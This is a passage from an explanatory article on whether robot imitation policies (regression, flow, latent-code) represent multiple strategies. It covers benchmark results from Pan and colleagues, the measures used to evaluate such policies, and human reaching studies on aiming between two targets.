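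When branching points are rare, the highest counts and where they occur would be more useful than the average count. Compressing the actions to two numbers could also merge strategies that differ in other ways, so these estimates may be too low.

Even so, the low averages are consistent with how well regression policies perform. On UR3 BlockPush, the regression policy achieved 1.99 of the 2 goals on average, more than any other policy. It also used the possible sequences of pushes almost equally, with an entropy of 0.98 bits across runs. A regression policy gives the same output for the same state, so this variety must have come from the different starting positions. Variety across runs is therefore poor evidence that a policy can choose between strategies from one state.

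Frequent replanning also limits the harm from averaging. Datres and colleagues trained policies on Push-T to predict 30 actions at a time, then varied how many the robot carried out before predicting again. When the robot carried out five, the regression policy scored 0.75 and the flow policy 0.81. With all 30, they scored 0.33 and 0.62. Replanning may help because a small early deviation can be enough to put the robot on one side, where the demonstrations all go in one direction. But on Kitchen, carrying out all 30 actions reduced both policies to completing about one task in four, so errors unrelated to averaging also build up between predictions.

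### Keeping one strategy of two

On the tissue task, averaging strategies does far more harm than losing one. Each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot. The entropy in the table measures how evenly each policy used the two sides.

| Policy | Entropy (bits) | Grasps in the sensitive area | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regression | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Flow | 1.00 | 1 | 19 |
| Latent code, penalty on each demonstration | 0.88 | 2 | 17 |
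| Latent code, overall matching (Sinkhorn) | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Latent code, overall matching (MMD) | 0.98 | 3 | 13 |
| Latent code, flow prior | 0.76 | 0 | 16 |

(Sinkhorn and MMD are two ways of comparing the overall distribution of codes with the prior.)

The Sinkhorn policy collapsed to one side and succeeded 85% of the time. The MMD policy used both sides almost equally and succeeded 65% of the time, though with 20 attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. Regression and the Sinkhorn policy both have an entropy of zero, so entropy alone doesn't distinguish a consistently good grasp from a consistently dangerous one.

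Success rates have the opposite weakness, because they can stay the same when a policy loses a strategy. Both sides of the tissue were open on every attempt, so losing one did not lower the Sinkhorn policy's success rate.

### Twenty-eight benchmarks with matched networks

Diffusion and flow policies are popular partly because of the belief that they succeed by representing several strategies. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this belief on 28 benchmarks with inputs that included joint positions, camera images, 3D point clouds and written instructions. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given the flow policies better networks, so for each flow policy they trained a regression policy on the same network, with the noise input fixed at zero. They used three network designs and $\pi_0$, a large pre-trained robot model.

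Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which require precision. In one of them, Tool-Hang, the robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it. Tasks thought to have several strategies, including Push-T, showed little difference. The next table gives each method's success rate with its best network, when the policies received states instead of images. It includes a third method, which Pan and colleagues call the minimal iterative policy.

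| Task | Regression | Flow | Minimal iterative policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 95% | 98% | 97% |
| Kitchen | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Transport, skilled operators | 68% | 88% | 80% |
| Transport, operators of mixed skill | 28% | 52% | 62% |
| Tool-Hang | 68% | 86% | 92% |

The minimal iterative policy predicts an action, feeds 90% of it back into the network, and predicts again. In training, the second prediction starts from a mixture of 90% demonstrated action and 10% noise. The policy adds no noise when the robot runs, so it always gives the same action for the same observation. It cannot choose between strategies at a given state, yet it performs roughly as well as flow. This is good evidence that flow's advantage on these tasks does not come from representing a choice. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage to predicting in several steps, each with its own training target,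 and adding noise during training, neither of which helped much without the other.

They also looked for multiple strategies in the flow policies. They picked observations where a choice between strategies seemed most likely: Push-T with the robot on the block's axis of symmetry, Kitchen before the first task, and Tool-Hang just before insertion, where the human operators had paused for varying lengths of time. At each observation they sampled many actions from different noise. The samples formed a single cluster every time, and on Push-T they all went to the same side.

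In another test, the robot carried out the average of 64 sampled actions instead of a single sample. If the samples had split between the two sides of an obstacle, their average should have steered the robot into it.

| Task | Noise set to zero | One random sample | Average of 64 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 97% | 97% | 95% |
| Kitchen | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Tool-Hang | 78% | 80% | 76% |

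Finally, they built a deterministic Tool-Hang dataset by running a trained flow policy with its noise set to zero and keeping the successful runs. New policies trained on this dataset succeeded 72% of the time with flow and 64% with regression, compared with 78% and 58% when trained on the original human data.

Flow kept an 8-point advantage even though the demonstrator always did the same thing in the same state, so multiple strategies can't explain all of its lead. But the lead had been 20 points, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowing may reflect some hidden multimodality in the human data. The lead may also have narrowed because a trained policy's more regular movements are easier to imitate than a person's. On the other hand, the demonstrator was itself a flow policy, which might have made it easier for another flow policy to copy.

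### Unimodal data or a collapsed policy

A flow policy produces a single cluster of actions if the data contain only one strategy, or if they contain several and training lost all but one. Averaging 64 samples does almost no harm in either case. These two tests therefore measure how the policies behave and provide little evidence about the demonstrations.

On Push-T, collapse is the more plausible explanation. Pan and colleagues' samples were all on one side of a symmetrical block, which resembles the failure that Zhang and colleagues found even with balanced data.

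Their main conclusion still holds despite this objection, because having several strategies can't explain the success of a policy that has lost all but one. But this doesn't show that the demonstrations held only one strategy, or that a policy able to use the others would have no advantage.

Pan and colleagues attribute the single clusters to sparse data, which a policy can fit by switching abruptly between actions as the observation changes. On Kitchen, they ran each policy 1,000 times and recorded the order in which it completed tasks. Regression, the minimal iterative policy, and flow with or without noise produced a similar variety of orders. As with the block-pushing results, a deterministic policy can look varied across different starts.

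Distinguishing unimodal data from a collapsed policy requires counting the strategies both in the demonstrations near a state and in the policy's samples at that state. If the demonstrations near that state are too sparse for a count, the demonstrator could record more from the same state.

### Comparing the measures

In the earlier obstacle example, where demonstrators pass at offsets of about $-1$ and $+1$, different measures can rank the same models differently. The likelihood column shows how far each model's average log-likelihood on new demonstrations falls below that of a perfect model. The last column covers a case where something blocks the whole left side. The robot draws ten paths from the unchanged model, checks them for collisions, and succeeds if at least one is clear.

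| Model | Success with both sides open | Entropy of successful samples (bits) | Log-likelihood lost | Success with the left blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left and right equally | over 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Left 98%, right 2% | over 99.9% | 0.14 | 1.3 | 18% |
| Left only | over 99.9% | 0 | 99 | 0% |
| One Gaussian over both sides | 55% | 1 | 1.6 | 96% |

The first three models have the same ordinary success rate, and the first and last have the same entropy. Likelihood again penalizes dropping a strategy completely, but it is similar for a model that nearly always goes left and one that often hits the obstacle. The single Gaussian does surprisingly well when the left is blocked because the collision check rejects its bad samples. Without that check, it would succeed only about 27% of the time.

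Strategy coverage, the share of known strategies that succeed at least once, is more lenient than entropy. Datres and colleagues calculated it from evaluations of 200 runs, where a strategy that succeeds in only 1% of runs has an 87% chance of being counted. On the two navigation tasks with 16 strategies, their flow policies covered at least 98% of the strategies on average, although fewer than half of the runs succeeded.

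Held-out likelihood doesn't require anyone to label the strategies. However, it takes extra work to compute for a flow or diffusion policy, and a regression policy has no likelihood until someone assumes a spread around its output. Researchers often report squared error on held-out actions instead, but this is a poor substitute. In the obstacle example, always predicting the centre of the obstacle gives an expected squared error of 1.01, while a policy that samples the two sides correctly gives 2.02 because it picks the opposite side from the demonstrator half the time.

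A policy with lower squared error can succeed less often, even when there is little sign of several strategies. On Tool-Hang with one of the networks, Pan and colleagues' regression policy had a held-out error of 0.063 and succeeded 20% of the time, while their flow policy had an error of 0.080 and succeeded 76% of the time.

Blocking a route comes closest to measuring what an extra strategy is worth. Benchmarks rarely include such a test, and Datres and colleagues evaluated their policies in the environments used for training. The nearest equivalent is the search experiments in truck unloading, where the policy with more varied plans gave the robot better options. A realistic test would also have to show the policy the obstruction, and the policy might respond badly to this unfamiliar observation even if it had kept both strategies. Testing with and without the visible change would distinguish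 this failure from the loss of a strategy.

### When people aim for the middle

All these measures treat a movement between two strategies as an error, but people sometimes make such movements on purpose. In a common experiment, two possible targets appear and the participant has to start reaching before learning which is correct. Many people first aim between the targets, then turn towards the correct one when it is revealed.

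The average across trials can't show whether a person aimed between two targets or reached straight for one of them each time. Suppose the targets are 30° to the left and right. If the person reaches for the left target on half the trials and the right target on the other half, the average starting direction is 0°. It is also 0° if they aim between the targets every time. The individual trials form two clusters at $-30°$ and $+30°$ in the first case and a single cluster around 0° in the second.

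In *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, Wong and Haith (2017) measured the starting direction of the reach on every trial and fitted a mixture model to estimate how often people aimed between the targets. They asked 16 participants to reach slowly in some blocks and fast in others. A slow reach leaves time to turn, so aiming for the middle should be more useful than in a fast reach. The next table groups the trials by the hand's speed early in the reach.

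| Early speed | Reaches aimed between the targets | Success when aiming between | Success when aiming at one target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20–0.30 m/s | 75.6% | 74.5% | 48.3% |
| 0.40–0.50 m/s | 15.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% |

People mostly used whichever approach worked better at each speed. Wong and Haith conclude that the middle movement is a single deliberate plan. The older explanation is that the brain prepares a movement to each target and unintentionally blends them, much as a regression policy does. That explanation doesn't predict an effect of speed, but it might still hold for hurried decisions, so in a second experiment people had to start within 400 milliseconds of seeing the targets. They aimed between the targets on 21% of trials in slow blocks and 3% in fast blocks, so having less time to prepare did not make the middle movement more common. In another study that Wong and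 Haith cite, people stopped aiming for the middle when a virtual barrier stood between the targets and went directly to one side, as people do when walking around a table.

In *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization*, Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017) used grip force rather than direction to test whether people who reach between two possible targets are blending two plans or following a single plan made for the middle movement. Participants held an object that a robot pulled sideways, so reaching to either target required a strong grip, while moving down the middle required very little. Blending the two plans should therefore produce a strong grip even on a middle movement, while a single plan for that movement should produce a light one. The results supported the single plan.

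Researchers still disagree about how far this explanation goes, and *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity* (2022) describes the cause as under debate. *Motor planning under uncertainty* (2021) criticises another study cited in support of the explanation, in which the target sometimes jumped shortly before the reach began. People already knew where the target was by the time they moved, so their intermediate movements may reveal little about planning under uncertainty.

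A robot's regression policy that starts these reaches toward the middle would be copying what people usually did if the demonstrations were slow, but would mostly be making an averaging error if they were fast. Several of Wong and Haith's participants never aimed between the targets. Similar studies have often excluded such people from analysis, which makes the middle movement look more universal than it is.
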